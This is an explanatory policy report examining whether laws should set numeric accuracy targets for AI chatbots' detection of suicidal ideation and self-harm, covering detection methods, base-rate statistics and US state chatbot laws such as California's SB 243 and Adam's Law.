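# Should law set numeric accuracy targets for AI self-harm and crisis detection?

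## What is crisis detection in chat, and what are the three ways to regulate it?

Crisis detection in an AI chatbot means deciding from a conversation whether the user is expressing suicidal ideation or self-harm. Suicidal ideation is the clinical term for thoughts of ending one's life, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an active plan. Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die. It is distinct from suicidal ideation, but chatbot companies usually look for the two together. Both appear in conversations with general assistants (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta AI) and with products built for mental health support.

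According to Hanson's article for the Future of Privacy Forum, *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, nearly a dozen US states now require some chatbot operators to detect expressions of self-harm or crisis and refer the user to help. Lawmakers must decide, or leave someone else to decide, how good that detection has to be, and they can choose among three approaches. A numeric target sets a figure that the system's measured performance must reach. A reasonable care standard requires the operator to act as a reasonable operator would, which a court judges after harm has occurred. A process requirement obliges the operator to adopt, document, audit or report certain procedures, whatever results they produce. The choice depends a good deal on how detection systems work.

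### How a service notices a crisis

The first detector is the language model that writes the replies. Companies train it to recognise distress and respond differently. In a post on protecting its users' well-being, Anthropic describes two ways to shape this behaviour. One is a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The other is reinforcement learning, which rewards appropriate replies during training. This kind of detection usually produces no separate score or flag, so an outsider can tell that the model recognised a crisis only by reading its reply.

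Many services therefore add a classifier, a smaller AI model that scans conversations as they happen, scores them and flags those that score above a set threshold. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the helpline banner that sometimes appears in Claude comes from such a detector, not from Claude itself. OpenAI also runs classifiers over its model's replies and blocks those that break its safety rules. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company admitted that the classifiers had missed some replies they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated how serious the content was, and said that it was adjusting the thresholds.

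A classifier can miss what a reader of the whole conversation would understand. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs most of the paper's authors. One user had explained a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and degrees of suicidal risk. When the user later sent messages only in the code, the classifier did not flag them, because they no longer mentioned self-harm or suicide explicitly.

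Some services have people review the conversations that software flags. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mostly about violence, explains that automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without capturing the intent behind it, so trained staff read the flagged material in context. Human review is slower and more expensive than a classifier, and it means a stranger reads the conversation. Companies tend to reserve it for cases where they may contact someone outside the chat.

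### What a flag can set off

The mildest response is a message with a hotline number. Claude shows a banner with helplines and a tool for writing a personal safety plan, and if the user dismisses it, it doesn't reappear for about two hours. The next step up is to change the chatbot's reply. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) lists de-escalating, refusing harmful details and steering toward safer alternatives. A service can also interrupt the conversation. ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, and an operator could end the exchange altogether, although Hanson finds no state law that sets a threshold for doing so. None of these responses requires telling anyone other than the user.

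A human usually reviews a case before an alert is sent. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the fullest published account of the whole process, from detection to alert. An adult user nominates one person in advance, and that person must accept. If automated monitoring then detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and a small team reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short notice that self-harm came up, without any of the conversation. The process works only for people who have set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that neither the reporter nor several other users had ever received a prompt about the feature, and that it did not work in voice conversations.

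For teenagers, the alert goes to a parent. According to *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, OpenAI alerts parents with linked accounts after its reviewers find a serious self-harm concern. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) describes a similar system with a lower threshold, in which staff check every flagged chat and alert the parent even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Google appears to be building parent alerts for Gemini, as Schenck and AssembleDebug reported in November in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (2026).

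The most intrusive step is a call to emergency services. Meta said in July 2026 that it was building a way to alert them when an adult's or teenager's conversations with Meta AI suggest an imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in the previous year. In August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A month later, it wrote in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it was working out when to contact emergency services, for instance if a teenager's life seemed to be in immediate danger and no parent could be reached.

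### Detecting a thought is not predicting an act

Discussions of crisis detection often confuse it with prediction. Detection means identifying whether a user is expressing suicidal thoughts now, which a clinician can check by reading the conversation. Prediction means estimating whether the person will later attempt suicide or die by it, which only a hospital or death record can confirm. If someone tells a chatbot that they want to die, a detector is correct to flag it even if they never attempt suicide.

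Algorithms have a poor record of predicting suicide and self-harm. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of algorithms designed to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records. Depending on the outcome and study design, the algorithms identified between 45% and 82% of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. Of the people they marked as high risk, only 6% to 17% did so. The review concludes that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. It excluded studies whose only outcome was suicidal ideation, so its figures don't show how well a chatbot can recognise suicidal thoughts that a user has expressed.

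Hanson's article shows how easy it is to confuse the two tasks. Hanson objects to laws that demand "evidence-based" detection because no scalable, universally validated method exists for predicting a person's intent outside clinical settings. That may well be true, but most of the duties the article describes depend on what a user expresses. The objection is stronger for the more intrusive responses. Meta's test for contacting emergency services is "imminent risk", which is a judgement about what will happen in the next hours or days. A system can be excellent at spotting suicidal thoughts and still be bad at making that judgement.

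### Counting hits and misses

Scoring a detector requires someone, usually a clinician, to judge which conversations contain a crisis. These judgements are the reference standard. Each conversation then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether a crisis was present and whether the system flagged it. The illustrative numbers below assume 1,000 conversations, 20 of which contain a crisis.

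| | Crisis present | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of conversations in which a crisis is present, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of crises that the system flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of conversations without a crisis that the system does not flag, here 931 of 980, or 95%. The other 49 are false alarms. Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flags that are real crises, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. A company could truthfully advertise that this detector catches 90% of crises, even though nearly three-quarters of its flags are wrong.

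All of these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold, which the operator chooses. Suppose the operator raises it, and the detector now flags 14 of the 20 crises, with 10 false alarms. Sensitivity falls to 70%, while positive predictive value rises to 58%. In the audit of Ash, Stamatis and colleagues had a language model read each of 10,000 conversations four times and counted how many readings produced a flag. With a threshold of one flag in four readings, 576 conversations qualified for a further check. With a threshold of three in four, only 258 of those would have qualified. A detector's ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. A deployed system runs at one point on that curve, called its operating point.

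### One missed message under three rules

Hanson describes a test in which a chatbot received the message "I wonder about death lately, but not how or when it would happen." The chatbot treated it as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

A numeric target might require the system to flag at least 95% of such messages. A regulator would check this by running the system on a test set. If the set held 200 such messages, the operator could miss ten and still comply, so missing this one message would not prove a violation. If the system classifies every vague remark about death as philosophy, whether it passes depends on how many vague remarks the test's builders included.

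A reasonable care standard would require something like reasonable care to notice such messages, and nobody would have to measure anything in advance. If the user came to harm and the family sued, a court would look at this message and at what the operator did about messages like it. It would ask whether the operator knew its model was weak on passive ideation, whether a remedy was available, and whether competitors had adopted it. A published test showing the weakness would make the case harder to defend. An operator could lose over one missed message even if its model had 99% sensitivity, while one whose model had 80% might never face a claim.

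A process requirement might oblige an operator to keep and publish a protocol for noticing such messages. A regulator would then check that the protocol exists and that the operator follows it. Anthropic has published one for suicidal ideation and self-harm. It covers model training, automated detection, referral to helplines and regular evaluation, but contains no performance figure. Under this rule, the missed message is a breach only if the operator departed from its own protocol. Many of the state laws also require operators to report the number of referrals, but that number excludes crises that nobody noticed.

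### What a number has to specify

A rule such as "Flag at least 95% of such messages" cannot be applied until the law defines which messages count. A law could count only active plans, or passive ideation as well, or self-injury without any wish to die. Anthropic's detector is also meant to respond to fiction centred on suicide and to users who want to help somebody else, so a test that counted only users in crisis would score some of its intended flags as false alarms. Clinicians do not always agree either. In the Ash audit, two reviewers agreed on whether suicidal ideation or self-injury was present in 97% of the conversations. Agreement on whether a chatbot's response was good was lower, at 71% to 77% among the experts in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of chatbot safety in conversations with adolescents, clinicians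 still disagreed after two rounds of calibration. The evidence on agreement therefore supports a target for detection better than a target for response quality, though the Ash figure comes from a single product.

A detection rate depends just as much on whether it counts messages, conversations or users. A user may express the same thought in ten messages of one conversation. If the system flags only the third, it has caught 10% of the messages but 100% of the conversations and users. This is one reason OpenAI publishes separate prevalence figures for users and messages. OpenAI also reports that risk sometimes becomes visible only across several conversations, and its models now keep short, temporary notes of earlier warning signs. A test on isolated messages would not measure any benefit from those notes.

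The number of misses also depends on what the regulator tests. In the Ash audit of 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal ideation or self-injury that the classifier had missed, but the conversational model had supplied crisis resources in 77 of them. A regulator would therefore record 80 misses if it tested only the classifier and three if it tested the whole product.

A model's score can change by more than ten points depending on the test data. By Anthropic's own measurement, Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that carried clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations. It scored 91% when it had to continue real conversations that older versions had sometimes handled badly. (These scores are for the reply, not for detection alone.) Some tests use simulated users. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*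 (2026) used language models to play ten invented users in 90 conversations, each limited to 20 turns or 4,000 words, and clinicians rated the results. OpenAI chooses test cases that its models are likely to fail, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A legal target of 95% would therefore be easy to meet on single messages but hard to meet on test cases chosen this way.

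Last, the law must name the figure. "At least 95% of such messages" sets a minimum only for sensitivity, so a system that flagged every message would meet it. The law must also set a maximum for false alarms or a minimum for positive predictive value. Again as an illustration, a complete target might use a random sample of the service's real conversations and require the product as a whole to offer crisis resources in at least 95% of those where two of three clinicians find active or passive suicidal ideation, and in no more than 2% of the others.

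## What do existing laws require of chatbots, and does any set a number?

No American law appears to set a numeric target for crisis detection in chatbots as of December 2026. State chatbot laws contain many other numbers, such as a two-hour daily limit for children and damages of $1,000 per violation, but those numbers don't govern how many crises a system must catch or how many false alarms it may raise. Most of the laws require operators to have a procedure but let them decide how readily it starts.

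### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) became law in October 2025. It covers companion chatbots, defined as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer-service bots, video-game characters that can only discuss the game, and simple voice assistants. Whether it covers general assistants is disputed. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained during drafting that the definition included them, and legislative staff have since written that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots.

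Operators may let a companion chatbot talk to users only if they maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include giving users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm a notice that refers them to a crisis service, such as a hotline. Operators must also describe the protocol on their websites. These duties apply to adult users as well as children.

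It is unclear whether an operator breaches the duty when its detector misses someone. The duty could be read as only requiring the operator to maintain a protocol, which it has still done if its system overlooks a message. It could also be read as requiring a notice after every expression of suicidal ideation, so that every miss is a breach. This second reading amounts to a sensitivity target of 100% with no limit on false alarms, which an operator could meet only by showing the notice to everybody. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Judiciary, *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), leans toward the second reading. It suggests that a user could sue if a chatbot fails to provide a required referral and the user then suffers a mental health episode. However, the committee was analysing an earlier draft, which worded the protocol duty differently.

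Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The committee explained that injury in fact means concrete harm, so a person could not sue over a procedural violation that harmed nobody. It expected that actual damages in a real claim would almost certainly exceed $1,000. A missed crisis is therefore likely to reach court only after someone has been harmed, as it would under a reasonable care standard. But the court would decide whether the operator broke the statute rather than whether it behaved reasonably.

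From July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year and what protocols they have for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. The office will post the data online.

### What changed in drafting

The July 2025 draft of SB 243 would have required more than the enacted law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), operators would have reported how many times they detected suicidal ideation in users and how many times a chatbot brought up the subject itself. Independent auditors would have checked compliance regularly, and operators would have published summaries of the results. The enacted law omits both counts and the audits. It also changes the purpose of the protocol from addressing suicidal ideation expressed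 by a user to preventing harmful output from the chatbot. Referral to a crisis service is one part of the enacted protocol.

Free speech law probably explains why the counts changed. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate controversial speech. The Judiciary Committee's staff warned that SB 243 might raise the same problem, because it would make companies identify and count a particular kind of expression by users, and said the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, was interested in narrowing the language. Counting referral notices partly avoids this problem, since a company then counts its own messages. The audits had different opponents. TechNet and its allies argued that audits and annual reports would add significant costs for general-purpose models without much benefit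 to users, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), an analysis prepared for the Assembly floor. Both analyses predate the final text, so neither is proof of why it changed.

The audits dropped from the draft were a bigger loss than the count of detections, which would have had the same flaw as the count of referrals. Both counts change when the operator changes its detection threshold. The illustrative detector from the previous section flagged 67 of 1,000 conversations, 18 of them real crises. If every flag produces a notice, the operator reports 67 referrals. If it then raises the threshold, so that the system flags 14 real crises and 10 false alarms, it reports 24. The Office of Suicide Prevention would see referrals fall by almost two-thirds and could not tell whether fewer users were in crisis or the company had changed a setting. An auditor with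 access to the service could have sampled conversations that the system did not flag, which is the only way to find misses, although the draft did not specifically require this.

### What "evidence-based methods" could mean

SB 243 also requires operators to "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define the phrase. The requirement appears in the section on annual reports, yet operators don't have to report any measurement of suicidal ideation.

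Several other states use the same phrase, according to Hanson, who considers two candidate methods from research. Natural language processing uses software to analyse what a person writes. In ecological momentary assessment, people answer short surveys throughout the day. Both methods depend on what people choose to disclose, and survey participation varies with study design and population. Researchers also disagree about which signals best predict self-harm.

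The most natural reading is that someone must have tested the method against a credible reference standard, such as clinicians' judgement. That would rule out an untested list of alarming words, but it would still allow a weak detector, because a study showing that a method catches 60% of crises is still evidence about the method. It would also leave the threshold open, since an operator could cite the same study for a strict setting or a lenient one.

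Gathering the evidence also raises a legal problem. Hanson points out that an algorithm's conclusion about someone's mental state can count as protected health data under Washington's My Health My Data Act and Connecticut's privacy law, both of which heavily restrict its use. Developers can strip identifying details from conversations before using them, but this often removes context that a detector needs. Laws in those states require operators to look for signs of crisis but also limit what they can do with them.

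### Adam's Law

California added a second statute, SB 1119, or Adam's Law, in September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill. The law's main duties begin in July 2027 and apply to operators that let children use their companion chatbots.

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is less strict. Operators have to act only if "the operator determines there is a credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. The operator must then give the child a quick way to connect to a crisis helpline, notify a parent whose account is linked to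 the child's (unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm), or do both. An operator could therefore comply without telling the parent, but it must tell a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

An earlier draft, from June, was stricter. It required notice to a linked parent within 12 hours if the child's account showed "a substantial risk" of harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The final version requires notice "as soon as practicable", and only if the operator itself finds an imminent threat. Both versions require predicting harm, not just detecting suicidal thoughts.

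Adam's Law brings back audits, requiring large operators to have an independent auditor examine their child safety measures by January 2029 and every two years after that. Those with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The auditor's report must document the testing behind each safety measure. Operators must also assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, list the public benchmarks they consulted, and, if they ran no other tests, justify relying on those benchmarks alone. So a company will have to show how it tested its crisis detection, but the law doesn't set a score to reach. The public will see only a high-level summary of the audit, and the full report stays confidential even if the attorney general obtains it.

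Under Adam's Law, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue for actual damages. Unlike SB 243, the law sets no minimum for those damages.

### AB 1988 and the mandatory pause

A third California bill, AB 1988, covered what happens after a flag in much more detail. Assembly Member Gail Pellerin introduced it in February 2026 with the backing of Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, a crisis care provider. The bill's trigger was a "credible crisis expression", meaning a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. The operator had to judge this "through contextual analysis rather than keyword detection alone". That wording would have ruled out detectors that only match keywords, but it set no accuracy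 requirement for the contextual analysis.

The original version required a supportive message with crisis contacts after the first such statement, and a 20-minute pause after a repeated or more serious one. Amendments in April replaced the timer with human review. If the system detected a second credible crisis expression within 72 hours, the chatbot had to stop conversing until an employee or agent of the company had read the exchange in context and chosen a response. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (2026) notes that the bill dictated no particular outcome, so the reviewer could resume the chat, suspend the account or notify someone, depending on the company's policy. The bill would also have required operators to report every credible crisis expression they detected, which would have restored the kind of count that SB 243 lost.

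The pause would have made false alarms much more disruptive for users. Suppose somebody who is not in crisis has ten conversations in 72 hours, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of such conversations. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least two flags, which would trigger a pause, is about 8.6%. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it drops to about 0.4%. In practice the errors would cluster, because a user writing a dark novel might set off the detector every evening. An operator facing complaints about locked conversations would have good reason to raise its detection threshold, and the bill would not have stopped it from missing more crises as a result.

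In support of the interruption, the bill's findings state that acute distress often passes and that a pause can reduce impulsivity. In *AB 1988* (2026), staff at the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses the state's therapists, recommended supporting the bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, opposed it unless amended, arguing that such a prescriptive law would raise privacy problems and could keep companies from adapting as guidance and technology changed (CCIA, 2026).

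AB 1988 passed the Assembly but seems to have died in the Senate. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) lists three committee hearings scheduled for June 2026, all cancelled at Pellerin's request. The last was marked as final. The legislative session has since ended, so supporters would need to introduce a new bill.

### The other states

The most recent count, Moen's *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026), lists twelve companion-chatbot laws in eleven states as of 25 October. It was published by the maker of a mental-health app and includes only statutes that could be read in an official source. Many more laws may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced this year across 37 states.

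Counts differ because people define the category differently. In *Chatbot laws* (2026), Eichen and Leong also counted eleven states as of June: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives a total of twelve but names the same eleven. Hanson includes New Hampshire, which is on neither list.

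New York's law took effect in November 2025. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), it requires operators to have protocols to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm, and to refer users to crisis services when they identify a risk.

Oregon's SB 1546 extends detection to self-harm "intent". People can think about suicide without intending to act, and those who do intend to act may not write it down. Hanson reads the law as requiring operators to analyse indirect signals. This should catch some people whom a search for explicit statements would miss, but it is also likely to raise more false alarms.

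Connecticut's SB 5 sets different standards for detection and response. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* reports that operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation or signs of self-harm, a duty in force since October 2026. For the response, the law calls for "clinical best practices and expertise". Hanson thinks this may be even more ambiguous than "evidence-based methods". The clinical standard does at least direct operators to an existing profession, whose members could testify about good practice. But clinicians develop their practices by treating patients they can question and follow up, and those practices may not transfer easily to a system reading millions of chats.

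State attorneys general generally enforce these laws. Hanson lists California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington as states that also allow private suits. Orrick cites Washington and Oregon as examples of states whose laws let individuals claim statutory damages, sums fixed by law that don't depend on proving a loss. But *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, mentions statutory damages only for Oregon and presents them as a step beyond Washington's law.

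A separate group of laws covers AI therapy. One of them, in Illinois, forbids licensed clinicians from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states" in their clients, as Moen notes. Therapists there therefore may not use AI to detect suicidal thoughts, although California requires companion chatbots to detect them.

### Who chooses the operating point

The table sorts the main laws, and AB 1988, by the three kinds of rule.

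| Law | What triggers the duty | What the operator must do | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | The user "expresses" suicidal ideation or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service under a published protocol | Process requirement, with private suits after injury |
| California SB 1119 (children) | The operator "determines" that a threat is credible and imminent | Notify a linked parent or offer direct helpline access | Process requirement, with a duty to reasonably mitigate risks |
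| New York Article 47 | The operator identifies a risk of self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service under a protocol | Process requirement |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Signs of suicidal ideation, self-harm or "intent" | Follow a protocol and refer the user to crisis resources | Process requirement, with private suits |
| Washington HB 2225 | Signs of suicidal ideation or self-harm | Follow a protocol and refer the user to crisis resources | Process requirement, with private suits |
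| Connecticut SB 5 | Suicidal ideation or signs of self-harm, which the operator must make reasonable efforts to detect | Respond using clinical best practices | Process requirement, with a reasonable care standard for detection |
| California AB 1988 (not enacted) | The monitoring system "detects" a credible crisis expression | Warn the user, then pause the chat for human review | Process requirement |

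The verb in the second column affects when an operator must act. Under AB 1988, the operator would have had to act only when its own system detected a crisis. A system with a sensitivity of 40% would have triggered the warning in 40% of crises, and the operator would have had no duty to the other users under that provision. The bill separately required a monitoring system but set no minimum performance standard for it. Adam's Law has a similar gap, since the duty to notify a parent or offer a direct line to help depends on the operator's own conclusion.

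SB 243 looks stricter because it applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, whether or not the software detects them. An outsider could read a conversation and decide that the user should have received a referral. But the law doesn't require anyone to look for such conversations, so the operator can choose its detection threshold with little risk of discovery until an injured user sues.

In Connecticut, the operator also picks the threshold, but the state could later argue that the choice was unreasonable. The operator therefore has some reason to compare its detector with competitors' and fix known weaknesses. But it can't know in advance whether catching 80% of crises is enough, or whether a detector that catches 95% has too many false alarms.

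### Congress and other countries

The United States has no federal statute on the subject, according to Moen. Congress has considered chatbot bills, and the Future of Privacy Forum tracks those that advance there and in the states. Its tracker sorts bills by about twenty features, including independent audits, testing requirements and harm detection, but none of the features is a required level of accuracy. This is only indirect evidence that none of these bills sets one, since a figure could appear in a bill's testing provisions, but a numeric target would be unusual enough that the tracker would probably list it separately.

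The law abroad is less certain. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and their providers to declare the accuracy metrics, but it gives no figure, and most companion chatbots fall outside the high-risk category. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly concerns content, including material that encourages suicide, rather than whether a service notices a user in distress. Australia's online safety codes, which now cover companion chatbots, likewise focus on keeping children away from harmful material. None of these is known to contain a numeric target for crisis detection. But regulators in all three places also issue guidance and technical standards, which could include a number without a change in legislation.

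## What does an accuracy figure mean when crises are rare?

A regulator needs to know roughly how often crises occur before it sets a numeric accuracy target in guidance. A detector that works well where crises are common can produce mostly false alarms where they are rare, and they are very rare on general-purpose chatbots.

### How often users express suicidal thoughts

The best-known estimates come from OpenAI, which reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025), so the first figure is about 1.2 million people a week.

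The two percentages differ in definition as well as in unit. The figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes hints and thoughts without intent. The share of users who showed any sign of suicidal ideation would therefore be higher than 0.15%, though OpenAI did not publish how much higher. That share would also be higher over a month than over a week.

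OpenAI warned that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the results considerably. In a footnote on the trade-off between precision and recall, it said it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

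Newer figures are scarce. In May 2026 OpenAI again called such conversations uncommon but gave no new percentages. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no complete public data on how many chatbot conversations involve US users seeking support over suicidal ideation or self-harm.

The closest thing to an independent estimate covers mental health in general. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. Mental health conversations made up 0.21% of the total when the researchers counted only those in which a real person asked for help with a psychological problem, and 4.90%, or 23 times as many, when they counted any that touched on mental health.

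Even the 4.90% is less reliable than it looks. The classifier had a specificity of 95% when checked against human reviewers on 370 conversations, so it wrongly labelled about one unrelated conversation in twenty. At that rate it would produce about 31,000 false alarms across the whole collection, more than the 30,394 conversations it labelled in total. Either the classifier did better on the full collection than on the test sample, or hardly any of those conversations were about mental health. OpenAI's estimate could have the same problem. A detector with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag 0.1% of users, which is two-thirds of the 0.15% it was supposed to measure. OpenAI gave no error rates for its detector.

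### From the base rate to the flags

Taking 0.15% as the base rate anyway, Bayes' rule gives the share of flags that are real. The derivation only requires counting. The real flags are the people in crisis multiplied by the sensitivity. The false flags are everyone else multiplied by the false-alarm rate, which is one minus the specificity. Dividing the real flags by all flags gives the positive predictive value:

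PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If 1,500 of a million weekly users are in crisis, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1,350 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. About 12% of the 11,335 people flagged are in crisis. The table repeats the calculation for other specificities, and for messages, using OpenAI's figure of 0.05%, while keeping sensitivity at 90%.

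| Specificity | False flags per million users | Share of flagged users in crisis | False flags per million messages | Share of flagged messages that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49,925 | 3% | 49,975 | 1% |
| 99% | 9,985 | 12% | 9,995 | 4% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 57% | 1,000 | 31% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 93% | 100 | 82% |

The share of flags that are correct depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. If the detector with 99% specificity caught every crisis, that share would rise only from 12% to 13%. Raising specificity to 99.9% instead would increase it to 57%. For half of its flags to be correct, the detector needs a specificity of about 99.87%. A legal target rounded to whole percentages would therefore be far too coarse, because "99%" could mean anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, and a detector at the low end would produce three times as many false flags as one at the high end.

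On a service with 800 million weekly users, 99% specificity means about 8 million people wrongly flagged every week, alongside 1.08 million rightly flagged.

A second check helps a great deal because the first has already raised the base rate. Among the 11,335 flagged users, 12% are in crisis, up from 0.15% before the first check. Suppose a second detector with the same error rates examines only those users, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's. It keeps 1,215 of the real cases and only about 100 of the false ones, so 92% of the final flags are right, but overall sensitivity falls to 81%. Real systems would gain less, since detectors often misclassify the same messages. The example shows why one company can truthfully report both 12% and 92% for the same product, and why lawmakers have to specify whether a target applies before or after review.

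### The system that never flags anyone

In statistics, accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. A system that never flags anyone is right about all 998,500 users who are not in crisis and wrong about the other 1,500, so it is 99.85% accurate. The detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity is only 98.99% accurate. Under a law whose only requirement was 99% accuracy, the detector would fail even though it catches nine crises in ten, and the system that never flags anyone would pass.

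The problem remains with better detectors. With a specificity of 99.9%, the detector's accuracy rises to 99.89%, barely above that of flagging nothing. Counted by message, flagging nothing is more accurate, at 99.95% compared with 99.90% for the detector.

Negative predictive value, the share of unflagged users who are not in crisis, is just as uninformative. It is 99.98% for the working detector and 99.85% for the system that never flags anyone, so a company could advertise a high figure with either one.

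One possible fix is to use balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which a detector that never flags anyone scores only 50%. But balanced accuracy gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity scores 94.5%, and so does one with 99% sensitivity and 90% specificity, although the second wrongly flags ten times as many people. A law can avoid this problem by setting separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity.

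Agreement between reviewers, whose judgement is the reference standard, can mislead in the same way. Two clinicians who never mark anything as a crisis agree 100% of the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance. In the study by McBain and colleagues, reviewers agreed on 94% of conversations, but their kappa was only 0.65. The 97% agreement in the audit of Ash, the mental-health chatbot, works out to a kappa of roughly 0.9. Those reviewers read conversations that a language model had already picked out, and nearly a quarter of these contained suicidal ideation or self-injury, so chance alone would have produced only about 65% agreement.

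### The same detector on different services

The base rate depends on who uses a service and why. In the Ash audit, Stamatis and colleagues also had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had scored them. The clinicians found suicidal ideation or self-injury in six, or 1.0%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 2.2%. It is still probably well above the rate on a general assistant.

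The table shows how the illustrative detector (90% sensitivity, 99% specificity) would perform on several services. The crisis rate for the companion app is an assumption. The other services' rates come from OpenAI and the Ash audit, although OpenAI counted users and the audit counted conversations. The last row shows a test set in which half the cases are crises.

| Where the detector runs | Base rate | Real flags per million | False flags per million | Share of flags that are real |
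|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 0.15% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Companion app | 0.5% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| Therapy app | 1.0% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| Balanced test set | 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

The number of false flags hardly changes between the three services, but the share of flags that are real, called the positive predictive value, quadruples. If a law required a positive predictive value of 40%, the therapy app would pass and the general assistant would fail, even if both ran the same software. If a company quoted the 99% from its test set, that figure would be true only of the test set.

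The Ash audit provides a real example. The language model that the researchers used to search for crises flagged 11 of the 600 conversations, including all six real ones. It had a specificity of 99.2%, and 55% of its flags were right. If it kept the same error rates at a base rate of 0.15%, only about 15% would be right. (Its perfect sensitivity rests on six cases, and the researchers put the lower limit at 54%.)

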